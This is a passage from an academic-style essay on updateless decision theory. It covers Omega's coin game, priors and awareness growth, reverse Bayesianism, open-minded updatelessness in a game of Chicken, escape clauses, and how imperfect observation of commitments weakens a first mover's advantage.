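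Demski doesn't present eventual learning as a true requirement of rationality, and raises the main objection to it in a dialogue with an imaginary Bayesian. The objection is that an agent that updates after a year is dynamically inconsistent. In the first week it would want to commit to paying indefinitely, because it still values every later payment at $4,950.

The agent could instead stay fully updateless and start from a prior that limits how strongly one branch can depend on another. The imaginary Bayesian also objects that this prior is a delusion unless the world really limits such links. Demski grants, at least for the sake of argument, that nothing in reality forbids them. Learning theorists often assume that an environment contains no deadly traps, because an agent can't safely explore one that does. Demski suggests studying a limit on cross-branch links as a similar assumption.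 It is still an open problem whether a broad prior could let an ordinary updateless agent learn about its world and still pay Omega when it should.

Another proposal, which Demski credits partly to Scott Garrabrant, treats the choice of policy as a bargain between hypotheses, each with its own interests. The weight each hypothesis gets depends on the bargain, so the two outcomes of a fair coin need not be weighted equally. In Demski's example, Omega comes five times and the agent has $500. The agent maximizes the product of what it ends up with in the two branches, which is a standard solution to bargaining problems when neither side gets anything without a deal.

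| Times the agent pays | Wealth in the winning branch | Wealth in the paying branch | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | $25,250 | 0 |

Paying all five times gives the highest average, while paying twice gives the highest product. The product's result fits the intuition that the agent should help the other branch, but only up to a limit. This is weak evidence for bargaining, because an ordinary updateless agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth would also stop at two. The policy with the highest product also has the highest average logarithm.

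The result also depends on assuming that both branches get nothing if they fail to agree. If the paying branch could keep its $500, it would have no reason to accept any of these deals. Demski acknowledges that the other branch has nothing to offer the paying branch, and imagines the payments as part of a larger bargain that no one has yet worked out.

Economists have tried something similar with dates in place of hypotheses. In *Time-Consistent Institutional Design*, Brendon and Ellison (2015) consider policymakers at different times who disagree about which promises to make and keep. They look for policies that satisfy a Pareto criterion, meaning that no change could help one of these policymakers without hurting another. A policy can meet this criterion at every date even when no policy is best at every date. However, these policymakers all exist at some point in a single history, whereas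 a hypothesis may describe a world that never exists.

### Trusting one's own prior

The imaginary Bayesian's deeper objection is that an updateless agent gives up money in one branch only when it expects, based on its prior, a larger gain elsewhere, so a rule that stops it would make it ignore good reasons. The agent also has no better standard than its prior, which is the most accurate description of the world it can give. A result by Ben Levinstein suggests that any agent that rates possible beliefs by how useful they will be for its decisions will rate its own highest.

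Demski replies that this is true only of alternatives the agent can specify. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are, and she can think the same about her own future beliefs. The Bayesian answers that Alice will use Bob's beliefs once she learns them, without changing her prior. But she may be unable to plan for this, for the same reason that a limited agent can't write down a policy for every state of belief.

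The dialogue then turns to people who want to build an updateless machine. They know exactly what they value and how to make the machine updateless, and only have to choose its prior. The Bayesian would use the builders' own prior, because a broader one would give up things they care about for the sake of worlds they don't believe in. But the builders don't know precisely what their prior is. Suppose they have narrowed it down to two candidates, and the machine will be able to work out which one is right. If the machine is updateless about this question, the wrong candidate will influence its choices forever, so the Bayesian agrees that it should update on the answer.

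An updateless machine can also make its acts depend on which candidate turns out to be right, so it goes wrong only where there are cross-branch payoffs. Suppose, in another constructed case, that the wrong candidate gives Lizard World a probability of 0.01 and the right one gives it zero. A machine that keeps both candidates at even odds gives Lizard World a probability of 0.005, and refuses to pay Omega if the lizards' reward is more than $89,550. A machine that updates on which candidate is right ignores the lizards.

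Demski thinks that people are in the same position as this machine. They are still finding out which prior they should endorse, so they shouldn't yet be updateless about it. This view treats some priors as better than others by a standard beyond the agent's present opinion. Dai also sees what priors should contain as an unsolved part of philosophy. In the discussion of *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, another commenter took the opposite view that priors are subjective. On this view, agents with a given prior tend to do well in the kinds of universe it makes likely, and no prior is best in every kind.

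Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, works out a rule for agents who are unsure of their own starting point. The paper replies to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who describe a case in which Satan offers Eve an apple in infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last. If she takes infinitely many, she loses Eden, which is worth 10 units to her. Each piece is worth having whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and gets the whole apple, worth 1 unit, for a net loss of 9. She would bind herself to stop somewhere if she could. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that nothing is wrong with her way of deciding and that she merely lacks the ability to bind herself. Meacham objects that an Eve who can bind herself is in a different situation, and that better rules exist for the Eve who can't.

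Meacham's alternative is cohesive decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have bound itself to do at the beginning. It scores each complete strategy S by

Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w), summed over all possible worlds w,

where ic stands for its initial credences, or degrees of belief, and iu for its initial utilities. This is updateless choice with the initial credences as the evaluation prior. In a second version, the agent uses its present utilities u and replaces ic with an estimate:

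Σ cr(icᵢ) × Σ icᵢ(w : S) × u(w).

The inner sum gives the strategy's score under icᵢ, one guess about the initial credences. The outer sum averages these scores, weighting each by cr, the agent's present credence that the guess is right.

In a constructed example, an agent playing Omega's game for $100 and $1,000 has seen heads and can't remember its original beliefs exactly. It is 80 percent sure that it gave tails a probability of 0.5, in which case a policy of paying is worth $450. Otherwise it gave tails 0.05, and the policy is worth −$45. The expected value is $351, so the agent pays. If it then finds an old notebook that makes it 95 percent sure the probability was 0.05, the expected value falls to about −$20, and it refuses. The agent has updated on evidence about its prior but is still updateless about the coin.

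The rule doesn't specify which credences count as initial. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use a person's actual first beliefs, since their last ones seem to have as good a claim. A more attractive choice is the agent's ur-prior, meaning the credences it ought to have if it had no evidence. Another is the initial credences of an ideal person in the agent's situation. With either of these, estimating the prior means working out what would have been reasonable to believe, so an agent that came to think the lizards never deserved much weight could stop obeying them. It would still need a way to distinguish a better view of what was reasonable from knowledge of how things turned out.

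### When the prior hardly matters

Some problems have the same answer for almost any prior. *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls these all-upside cases, because updateless choice benefits the agent that makes it. In mixed-upside cases, such as Omega's game, the benefit goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes exist.

The standard all-upside case is Agent Simulates Predictor, a form of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. Before choosing, the agent can simulate the predictor to learn its forecast. An updateful agent does this and then takes both boxes, since their contents are already settled. Even a weak predictor can predict this, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets only $1,000. An agent that takes just the opaque box, whatever the simulation would show, is equally easy to predict and gets $1,000,000.

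The difference between the two kinds of case shows up when one compares policies world by world. For two policies π and π′,

V(π) − V(π′) = Σ p(w) × [u(w, π) − u(w, π′)], summed over all possible worlds w.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, taking one box earns $999,000 more than taking both boxes in every world where the predictor forecasts correctly. If the prior contains only such worlds, every term in brackets is positive, so the sum is positive whatever the weights are. In Omega's game, the terms in brackets are −$100 for heads and +$1,000 for tails, so the sum is positive only if the prior gives tails a probability above 1/11.

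Only part of the case for the saver's minimum-savings floor depends on the prior over needs, F. A floor that binds only for needs above β × θ_max helps at some needs and hurts at none, whatever F is. A floor that also binds at lower needs helps at some needs and hurts at others, so F has to justify it.

Demski suggests strong guarantees for cases where the gain is certain and a looser compromise for cases where it depends on the odds. An agent that is confident the predictor is competent could then take one box in Agent Simulates Predictor without first deciding which prior it endorses.

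Even this case is no longer all-upside if the prior includes lizards that reward agents for taking both boxes on Earth, because one of the brackets becomes negative. If the lizards have a prior probability of 0.01, they would have to offer more than about $98.9 million to change the agent's choice, compared with $44,550 in Omega's game. Whether a gain is certain therefore depends on which worlds the prior includes, and an agent may not yet have thought of all the worlds that matter.

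## What if the prior leaves out something important?

An agent can give a possibility the wrong probability, or it can fail to think of the possibility at all. In *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, Steele and Stefánsson (2022) distinguish not knowing which possible outcome will happen from not knowing what the possible outcomes are. The savings model includes only the first kind of ignorance, since self-0 knows every value the need θ could take.

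Never having conceived of an event also differs from giving it probability zero. As Schipper (2025) explains in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, someone who gives an event probability zero would bet everything they own that it won't happen. Someone who has never conceived of the event has no view on either side of that bet. Conditioning cannot give the new event a probability, because it only moves probability among possibilities the agent already has, whose probabilities already add up to 1. After awareness growth, when an agent comes to conceive of a possibility that its prior did not contain, it needs a new prior.

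The constructed savings example, with needs between 0.5 and 1.5 and β = 0.8, illustrates the damage. Self-0 sets a savings floor of 44.4 percent. Suppose a disaster it never imagined then raises the need to 3. Self-0 would have wanted to save 25 percent in this case, and an unrestricted self-1 would have saved 21 percent, so the floor does far more harm than the temptation would have. Even the 40 percent floor that self-0 could justify without probabilities drops to 25 percent when the highest possible need rises from 1.5 to 3.

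### Alice and the crazy predictor

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) studies awareness growth in a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or drive straight on. One driver, a predictor, moves first. The other, Alice, sees its move and then makes her own. A normal predictor forecasts Alice's policy perfectly and chooses the best response to it.

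Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves after it dares, and −10 if they crash. An updateful Alice who sees the predictor dare will swerve, since losing 1 is better than losing 10. A normal predictor foresees this, so it dares. An updateless Alice can plan to dare no matter what she sees. A normal predictor foresees this too, so it swerves and she gets 0.

Macé and colleagues then add a "crazy" predictor, which dares regardless of Alice's policy. Such a predictor could still be rational, since it might prefer crashing. In a more realistic bargaining problem, the other party might have committed to a demand because of some idea of fairness. Let p be Alice's prior probability that the predictor is crazy.

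| Alice's plan if the predictor dares | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected value | At p = 0.05 | At p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −10p | −0.5 | −5 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Alice should plan to swerve if p is above 1/10 and to dare if it is below. At p = 0.05, an updateless Alice dares even while she watches the predictor dare. A normal predictor would have swerved, so she knows this one is crazy and she is about to crash. She still dares, for the same reason an updateless agent pays Omega.

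Now suppose that Alice has never thought of the crazy predictor. She plans to dare and is certain that the predictor will swerve, but it dares. Macé and colleagues assume that this makes her think of the crazy type, although she might instead wonder whether she saw correctly. She now has to decide whether her old plan still binds her.

### Keeping the plan or revising it

A closed-minded updateless agent ignores awareness growth and keeps to its plan. Alice dares, as she would if she had never thought of crazy predictors. This approach is dynamically consistent, but works poorly if the prior left out something important. It would also be incomplete if Alice discovered a rule of the game that made her planned move impossible. She would then need some other way to choose, such as picking the closest permitted move.

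An open-minded updateless agent replaces its prior when its awareness grows. It asks what probabilities it should have assigned at the start, had it conceived of everything it can conceive of now. Macé and colleagues define two versions:

- The *ex ante optimal* version follows the policy that scores best under the revised prior, among the policies that fit what the agent has already done.
- The *unexploitable* version does the same unless revising its policy would let another party exploit it. In that case, it accepts only policies that were acceptable before its awareness grew.

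Revising a prior in this way differs from updating on the dare. If Alice decides she should have given crazy predictors a probability p of 0.05, she still dares, whereas an updateful Alice would swerve at any value of p. If she instead thinks the two types of predictor deserve equal probability, p is 0.5 and the ex ante optimal version of her swerves.

A normal predictor can take advantage of this. Alice's policy now covers three situations: she sees the predictor swerve, she sees it dare without thinking of the crazy type, or she sees it dare and does think of the crazy type. Before her awareness grew, she planned to dare in the first two, so only her choice in the third is undecided. Suppose her revised prior puts p at 0.5.

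If she would swerve there, a normal predictor can widen her awareness by daring. She then thinks of crazy predictors, revises her prior and swerves. She gets −1 against this predictor, whereas daring would have given her 0. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable when an adversary gains by widening the agent's awareness and the agent's revised choice does worse against that adversary than its old policy would have.

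If Alice would dare in that situation, a normal predictor foresees it and swerves, so nobody exploits her, but she crashes if the predictor really is crazy. Under the revised prior, this policy has an expected value of −5, compared with −1 for swerving, so it is not ex ante optimal. Her only other move is to swerve, which leaves her exploitable, so she cannot be both unexploitable and ex ante optimal.

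Randomizing can sometimes avoid the conflict. Suppose we extend the example so that the predictor has the same payoffs as Alice and can forecast how likely she is to dare, but not what she will do. Alice plans to dare in the third situation with a probability just above 1/10. A normal predictor then expects to lose slightly more than 1 by daring, so it swerves. Against a crazy predictor, Alice loses about 1.9 on average. Her plan is therefore worth about −1.9p, which is −0.95 at p = 0.5 and better than either fixed move. Once p exceeds about 0.53, swerving every time is best again, and a normal predictor can exploit her as before.

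### Does a revisable commitment lose its force?

Macé and colleagues prefer the ex ante optimal version. If Alice endorses her revised prior, she must regard swerving as the plan she should have had from the beginning, even though it lets some predictors exploit her. If she had conceived of both types from the start and thought them equally likely, she would also have planned to swerve, and a normal predictor would still have dared against her. Open-mindedness therefore leaves her no worse off than full awareness would have.

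The natural objection is that a commitment helps Alice in Chicken only because the other driver cannot talk her out of it. If one surprising dare can make her reconsider, her opponents have a reason to invent threats she has never imagined, wait for her to revise her prior, and benefit when she concludes that she should always have planned to give in. Opponents who expect her to respond this way have a reason to commit to such threats early.

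The objection is weaker if Alice can separate being reminded of the crazy type from being persuaded that it is common. The dare may bring such predictors to mind, but her revised prior should reflect how common they seemed likely to be before anyone moved. If she treats the dare as evidence that they are common, she is updating on it, and any normal predictor can frighten her. If she avoids this mistake, a normal predictor gains by daring only if her revised p will be above 1/10. But a limited agent may find it hard to work out what it should have believed about something it had never considered, just after seeing an apparent example of it.

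Macé and colleagues also ask when an open-minded agent would want to make itself closed-minded. They suggest that closed-mindedness may take less computation, that the agent may fear ending up with beliefs or preferences it now rejects, or that others may respond differently to the two kinds of agent. For example, an opponent may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make the policy a more effective commitment. The proof by Demski and colleagues that an agent never strictly prefers to bind itself does not cover cases where others respond differently, because it assumes a fair world.

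### Setting probabilities for a new possibility

Alice's decision depends on whether her revised p is above 1/10. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed the best-known rule for revising probabilities after awareness growth. If A and B are incompatible possibilities that the agent had already conceived of, the ratio of their probabilities should stay the same:

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B),

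where P is the probability before awareness grows and P⁺ the probability afterwards. For example, someone may think tonight's film is twice as likely to be in German as in French, having considered only thrillers and comedies. When it occurs to them that the film could be a drama, they should still think German twice as likely as French.

This rule does not determine what Alice should do. In a constructed example, she has already thought of two types of normal predictor, one twice as likely as the other. When she thinks of the crazy type, she could move to probabilities of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04 for the three, or to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Both keep the two-to-one ratio between the normal types, but she should dare under the first and swerve under the second.

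Schipper notes that the rule leaves the new probabilities open in this way, and also questions why the old ratios should survive when the agent has just learned that its prior was based on an incomplete list of possibilities. Schipper describes an agent who considers several priors and acts on the likeliest. Suppose it is 90 percent confident in one prior and 10 percent confident in another. When the agent becomes aware of new possibilities, there might be ten equally plausible ways to extend the first prior to them, with 9 percent each, but only one way to extend the second, which keeps its 10 percent. The agent then switches to the extended version of the prior it had thought unlikely. Each prior keeps its old ratios when extended, as the rule requires, but the ratios the agent acts on change. Averaging over all the priors, instead of picking one, would prevent the switch.

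Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), argue that the ratios should sometimes change. In one example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after saying they had to work late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that the pair may be planning a surprise party for you. This new possibility makes an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship, although you had considered both before.

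The ratios can also change when a new distinction divides old possibilities more finely. Suppose it occurs to you that the film's language could be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and prefers films with easy language, which you associate with thrillers. You should now think a thriller is more likely, relative to a comedy, than you did before. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the rule is reasonable only when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones.

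Two examples in Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021) suggest that no purely formal repair will work. In the first, you hear someone singing in the shower of a flat where Bob lives with his landlord. You give each of them probability 0.5, then realize there might be another tenant. It seems reasonable to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely, for instance at 0.4 each, with 0.2 for the other tenant. The probability that the singer is a tenant then rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

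In the other example, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. Your probability for heads should stay at 0.5, and Stonehenge should take its probability only from the lion. Before the discovery, your probabilities had the same pattern in both examples, so a rule that uses only those probabilities cannot give the right answer in both.

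Mahtani explains the difference by people's attitudes toward possibilities they aren't consciously considering. You would be mildly surprised to find another tenant in what looks like shared accommodation, but astonished to find one in the home of close friends who tell you everything. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to these examples by splitting awareness growth into two stages. The agent first revises its set of possibilities, then extends its beliefs to them. Roussos argues that a rule such as reverse Bayesianism can't be stated until there is a theory of the first stage.

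Following Mahtani's idea, Alice could start by asking how surprised she would have been, before the game, to meet a driver who never swerves. Her answer would depend on her earlier attitudes and not on the predictor's move, so a normal predictor would find it harder to frighten her. Macé and colleagues favor a more general method, in which an agent has principles for setting a prior over any set of possibilities and reapplies them whenever the set grows. Alice might, for example, consider what kinds of evolution could produce drivers who like to crash. Macé and colleagues admit that this method will often take too much computation, and that an agent may later find better principles, a problem that Demski addresses in defending open-mindedness.

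### Leaving room for surprises

An agent can suspect that its list of possibilities is incomplete before it learns what is missing. Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who assign a probability to discovering consequences they cannot yet imagine, and a utility to those consequences. In their work on rational planning, Steele and Stefánsson use a catch-all event, meaning roughly "something I haven't thought of." They suggest valuing it by deferring to a future self who is more aware but otherwise unchanged. In the simplest case, an outcome's value today is the probability-weighted average of the values this future self might give it.

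For example, suppose Alice thinks there is a 70 percent chance that her more aware self would value daring in the unknown case at −10, and a 30 percent chance that it would value it at 0. Daring in that case is then worth −7 to her now. If swerving is worth −1 to her whatever happens, she should plan to swerve when the catch-all has a probability above 1/7, or about 14 percent. These numbers are invented, but Steele and Stefánsson think people can estimate real ones from experience of similar decisions, since they often have some idea of how badly surprises tend to turn out in a given area of life.

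A catch-all makes rash commitments less likely, but Alice's problem can return. She might give the catch-all 5 percent, plan to dare, and later conclude that crazy predictors alone deserved 50 percent. She would still have to choose between the old prior and the revised one. In their earlier paper on belief revision, Steele and Stefánsson also doubted that an agent can always make sense of a catch-all. To define everything it has left out, the agent seems to need the complete list of possibilities that it lacks.

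Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, rejects a complete list of possibilities as a basis for planning. Hammond retells the story of Odysseus and the Sirens, the standard example of a person who binds himself against changing tastes. Earlier sailors thought they could either take a short route past the Sirens' island or make a long detour. The sorceress Circe told Odysseus about the danger, then about stopping the crew's ears with wax, and finally about having himself tied to the mast so that he could listen. In this version, Odysseus could bind himself only because he had become aware of new possibilities.

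Hammond proposes that an agent cut off its decision tree where it can no longer model the future, assign an estimated value to each cut-off point, choose the best plan, and revise the tree before its next decision. This is sensible for a lone decision-maker, who loses nothing by improving a plan later. But Alice's predictor has already responded to how she would revise her plan, so a policy of revising it can leave her worse off.

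### Contracts for events that nobody can describe

Economists face a similar problem with incomplete contracts, which do not specify what should happen in every case. They often attribute these gaps to the cost of foreseeing or describing events. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) prove that being unable to describe future events need not make a contract any worse under certain conditions.

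They argue that people ultimately care about payoffs. Suppose a buyer and a seller cannot yet describe the product they will trade, but they know what it might be worth to the buyer, what it might cost the seller, and how likely each combination is. They can write a contract about those values and costs. Once the product exists, they fill in the physical details through a procedure designed to give each of them a reason to report truthfully. The proof requires that the parties share a prior, that they either can commit not to renegotiate or are averse to risk, and that the best contract does not depend on features of the world that leave their preferences unchanged.

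The savings model already works this way. Self-0 doesn't have to imagine floods or weddings if it knows how likely each degree of urgency is. The disaster that raised θ to 3 did harm because self-0 had left that degree of urgency out of its prior.

Alice could use the same shortcut if she could estimate the chance that a policy of always daring would end in a loss of 10 for any reason. If that chance were above 1/10, she should plan to swerve, even if she did not know the reason. But she began certain that this policy would bring her 0, so her forecast of payoffs was wrong as well as her picture of the other driver, and the theorem does not apply to her. The predictor also has not agreed to any procedure that would make it reveal its type.

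In *Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (1999) points to a general tension between assuming that the parties are rational and assuming that transaction costs keep them from writing complete contracts. In *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, Maskin (2002) adds that the theorem does not make every contract complete, because gaps can have other causes. Much of the literature assumes that people use simple arrangements, such as giving one party the authority to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Ex ante optimal open-mindedness is similar, since the earlier Alice in effect gives a more aware Alice authority over cases she did not foresee. However, the later Alice must judge from the standpoint of the start of the game, not from what she sees the predictor do.

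### Escape clauses

An escape clause lets someone abandon a commitment in exceptional circumstances. The Philippine savings account's clause was a short list of events after which the bank released the money early. Such a list covers only events its writer thought of. In 1992, Susanne Lohmann modeled a clause that imposes a penalty for using it instead of listing events. A government appoints a central banker who cares more about low inflation than it does, which lowers average inflation but makes the bank respond too little to shocks to output. The government can still dismiss the banker if it accepts a known penalty. In ordinary times dismissal isn't worth the penalty, and after an extreme shock the banker gives way to avoid being dismissed.

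This approach doesn't require anyone to list the extreme shocks in advance, but it doesn't solve Alice's problem. Suppose she commits to daring but can still swerve after a dare for a penalty of K, and her later self is updateful. She then loses 1 + K if she swerves and 10 if she crashes. If K is below 9, she swerves against both types, so a normal predictor dares and she loses 1 + K every time. If K is above 9, she dares against both types. No penalty makes her dare against normal predictors and swerve only against crazy ones, because when she chooses, a crash is equally bad with either.

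The clause works better if the unforeseen event raises the stakes. In another constructed case, crazy predictors drive trucks, which Alice has never thought of, and she loses 30 if she crashes into one. With K at 9.5, she loses 10.5 by swerving. She would lose less than that in a crash with a car, so she dares against cars and normal predictors swerve, but she would lose more in a crash with a truck, so she swerves when one appears. She doesn't need to know about trucks beforehand, but she does need some idea of how large an unforeseen loss could be, because with K at 40 she would drive into the truck. And if a normal predictor could borrow a truck, it would do so to make her give way.

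Lohmann's clause therefore handles surprises that increase the loss from keeping a commitment at the time of choice. In Alice's original game, discovering the crazy type leaves that loss at 10 and changes only the probabilities she should have used when planning. An escape clause does not address this problem, because its terms have to come from a prior that already includes the crazy type.

The penalty for escaping a commitment may also be hard to know. In a later article, Lohmann writes that some scholars in effect treat the political penalty for overriding a monetary institution as infinite, while others treat it as zero. Lohmann takes a middle position, in which an audience punishes some broken commitments and ignores others. If the drivers Alice met later behaved like this audience, she might swerve for a truck without penalty, while swerving for a car could lead every normal predictor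 to dare.

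## Is being predicted as good as being bound?

Lohmann's penalty makes a choice worse for the later self, and the Philippine bank's lock removes a choice. An updateless agent has neither a penalty nor a lock. It is free to refuse when Omega asks for the $100, and a policy of paying benefits it only if Omega predicts that policy correctly.

A saver's lock works even if no one else knows about it, because it only has to stop the saver's later self. A commitment meant to influence someone else works only if that person learns of it. Before the toss, an agent might sign a contract that makes refusing Omega more expensive than paying. If Omega's forecast doesn't account for the contract, the agent loses $100 on heads and gets nothing on tails. So in Omega's game, a bound agent needs an accurate forecast as much as an updateless one does.

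### How accurate the forecast has to be

Let q be the probability that Omega forecasts the agent's policy correctly, whichever policy it is. On tails, an agent that would have paid receives the $1,000 with probability q, and an agent that would have refused receives it by mistake with probability 1 − q. With a fair coin, the policies are worth

- paying: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × q × $1,000 = $500q − $50
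- refusing: ½ × (1 − q) × $1,000 = $500 − $500q.

The advantage of paying is $1,000q − $550, where q is the predictor's accuracy, so paying is the better policy only if q exceeds 0.55. The advantage falls from $450 with a perfect predictor to $350 at q = 0.9 and $50 at q = 0.6.

For a cost c and a prize R, the condition is

q > ½ + c/(2R).

With Nesov's prize of $10,000, the threshold is 0.505, so a predictor barely better than chance is accurate enough. With a prize of $200 it is 0.75, and with a prize of $100 even a perfect predictor only lets the agent break even.

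*Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013) gives the matching figure for Newcomb's problem, where taking one box is better on average if the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. The threshold rises to roughly two thirds if money has logarithmic value, because the first $1,000 is then worth about half as much as $1,000,000.

A predictor's overall success rate can be misleading here. If nine people in ten refuse Omega, a predictor that always forecasts refusal is right 90 percent of the time, but no one gains by being a payer. With a fair coin, being a payer is worthwhile only if a payer's chance of the prize exceeds a refuser's by more than c/R.

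Greene also argues that the other party only has to predict what the agent will do. Derek Parfit imagined a motorist stranded in the desert, whom a stranger will drive home only in return for a reward paid on arrival. Parfit supposed that the motorist cannot lie convincingly, and other philosophers have described similar agents whose dispositions or intentions are visible to others. Greene replies that these traits matter to the driver only as evidence of whether the motorist will pay. If the motorist sincerely intends to pay but will decide against it on arrival, the driver will not get the reward.

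In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, by contrast, a billionaire pays $1 million to anyone who at midnight intends to drink an unpleasant toxin the next day, whether or not they then drink it. Omega rewards the act it predicts, so an intention helps the agent only to the extent that it makes the act more likely.

### When the observer has goals of its own

Omega responds by a fixed rule, but most parties that watch for commitments have their own interests, which can make small errors matter much more.

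*Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) studies a leader who moves first and a follower who sees the move imperfectly. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) works through Bagwell's example, which we can read as two firms choosing how much to produce. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower produces little | Follower produces a moderate amount |
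|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a lot | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader produces a moderate amount | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader does better with moderate output whatever the follower does, so both produce moderately and the leader gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader can produce a lot, the follower's best reply is to produce little, and the leader gets 5. Economists call this the Stackelberg outcome.

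Now suppose the follower misreads the leader's choice one time in a hundred. If the follower is certain that the leader has produced a lot, it will treat any sign of moderate output as an error and produce little regardless. But then the leader can switch to moderate output without changing the follower's behavior and get 6 instead of 5, so the follower's certainty was unjustified. Even with an error rate of one in a million, the only equilibrium left in pure strategies, where nobody randomizes, is the one in which both produce moderately and the follower ignores what it sees.

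*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) shows that this conclusion depends on ruling out mixed strategies, in which players randomize. The game also has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome. With a 1 percent error rate, the leader chooses high output 99 percent of the time. The follower always chooses low output when it sees high output, and does so about 49 percent of the time when it sees moderate output. An observation of moderate output is now as likely to be right as wrong (each has probability 0.01 × 0.99), so the follower has a reason to pay attention to it.

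The next table compares the leader's expected payoffs in the two equilibria with its payoff from high output against a mechanical follower, which produces little exactly when it sees high output.

| Accuracy of observation | Mechanical follower | Strategic follower, pure equilibrium | Strategic follower, mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 99% | 4.98 | 4 | 4.99 |
| 90% | 4.80 | 4 | 4.88 |
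| 75% | 4.50 | 4 | 4.50 |

The leader's payoff falls gradually against the mechanical follower because each extra error changes the follower's response in only a few more cases. High output remains better for the leader than moderate output until accuracy falls to 75 percent. A strategic follower acts on what it believes the leader did, and the signal is only part of its evidence. If it is already sure, it ignores the signal, and the leader's advantage can disappear at once. The loss is smaller in the mixed equilibrium, but Turocy calculates that this equilibrium also disappears once accuracy drops below 75 percent. The leader's payoff then falls from 4.50 to 4.

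Being updateless would not protect the leader. An updateless agent won't abandon a good plan later, but in Bagwell's argument the leader's original plan stops being the best one. If the follower ignores its signal, a policy of moderate output is worth 6 ex ante and one of high output is worth 5, so an updateless leader would also choose moderate output. The leader keeps its advantage only if the follower's belief changes whenever the leader's policy does, as it would if the follower formed that belief by simulating the leader.

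Theory alone does not settle which equilibrium people will reach. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998), students played a similar game for five rounds, with a new partner each round. Each version of the game had 20 leaders.

| Error rate | Leaders who chose the committing move in round 1 | In round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 14 |

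Noise discouraged leaders from committing at first, but with experience most of them committed, and most followers gave way. Huck and Müller take this as evidence for van Damme and Hurkens's argument. They also suspect that the players without noise grew bored, which would explain why commitment was no more common among them.

But five rounds is a short time, and models of long-run learning are less favorable to the leader. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, find that most of the learning processes they consider can settle on the equilibrium without a first-mover advantage. That equilibrium is stable because each player would lose by switching. In a large population that rarely experiments, play ends up there almost all the time.

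*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that, for games in general, small noise nearly always leaves at least one of the noise-free outcomes approximately intact. But nothing guarantees that the players will reach that outcome.

Observing the leader may also be costly. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small observation cost reduces payoffs to what they would be if the follower could not observe at all, because a follower who already knows what to expect has no reason to pay to observe. The value of commitment returns if the players are less than fully rational. It can also return if the follower chooses how much precision to buy. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse 2024) finds a mixed equilibrium in that case that fully preserves the value of commitment.

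An updateless agent faces the same difficulty with any predictor that has to spend effort on its forecasts. If the predictor thinks it already knows what such agents do, it may never examine this particular agent.

### Being easy to forecast

An agent that follows a simple policy can be easier to predict, but the policy may ignore useful information. In the monthly version of Omega's game, where one month in five brings an urgent bill, always paying was worth $260 and paying only in ordinary months was worth $360, given a perfect forecast in both cases.

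As a constructed variation, let Omega forecast "always pay" perfectly but get the conditional policy right only with probability q in each kind of month. The conditional policy is then worth $500q − $50 in an ordinary month and $500 − $500q in an urgent one, because Omega's mistakes in urgent months earn the agent an undeserved prize. Overall it is worth

0.8 × ($500q − $50) + 0.2 × ($500 − $500q) = $60 + $300q.

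This exceeds $260 only if q is above two thirds. With a less capable Omega, the agent does better by paying every time, even in months when paying hurts it badly. If Omega gave the prize only to agents it was certain would pay, the conditional policy would earn no prizes and would be worth −$40.

Even an ideal updateless agent, which has no biased later self to restrain, therefore still faces a trade-off between commitment and flexibility. It gives up flexibility so that the predictor can follow its policy, whereas the saver does so because of what the later self wants. The savings model doesn't include a predictor's limits, so its formulas for the best savings floor don't show how simple the agent's policy should be.

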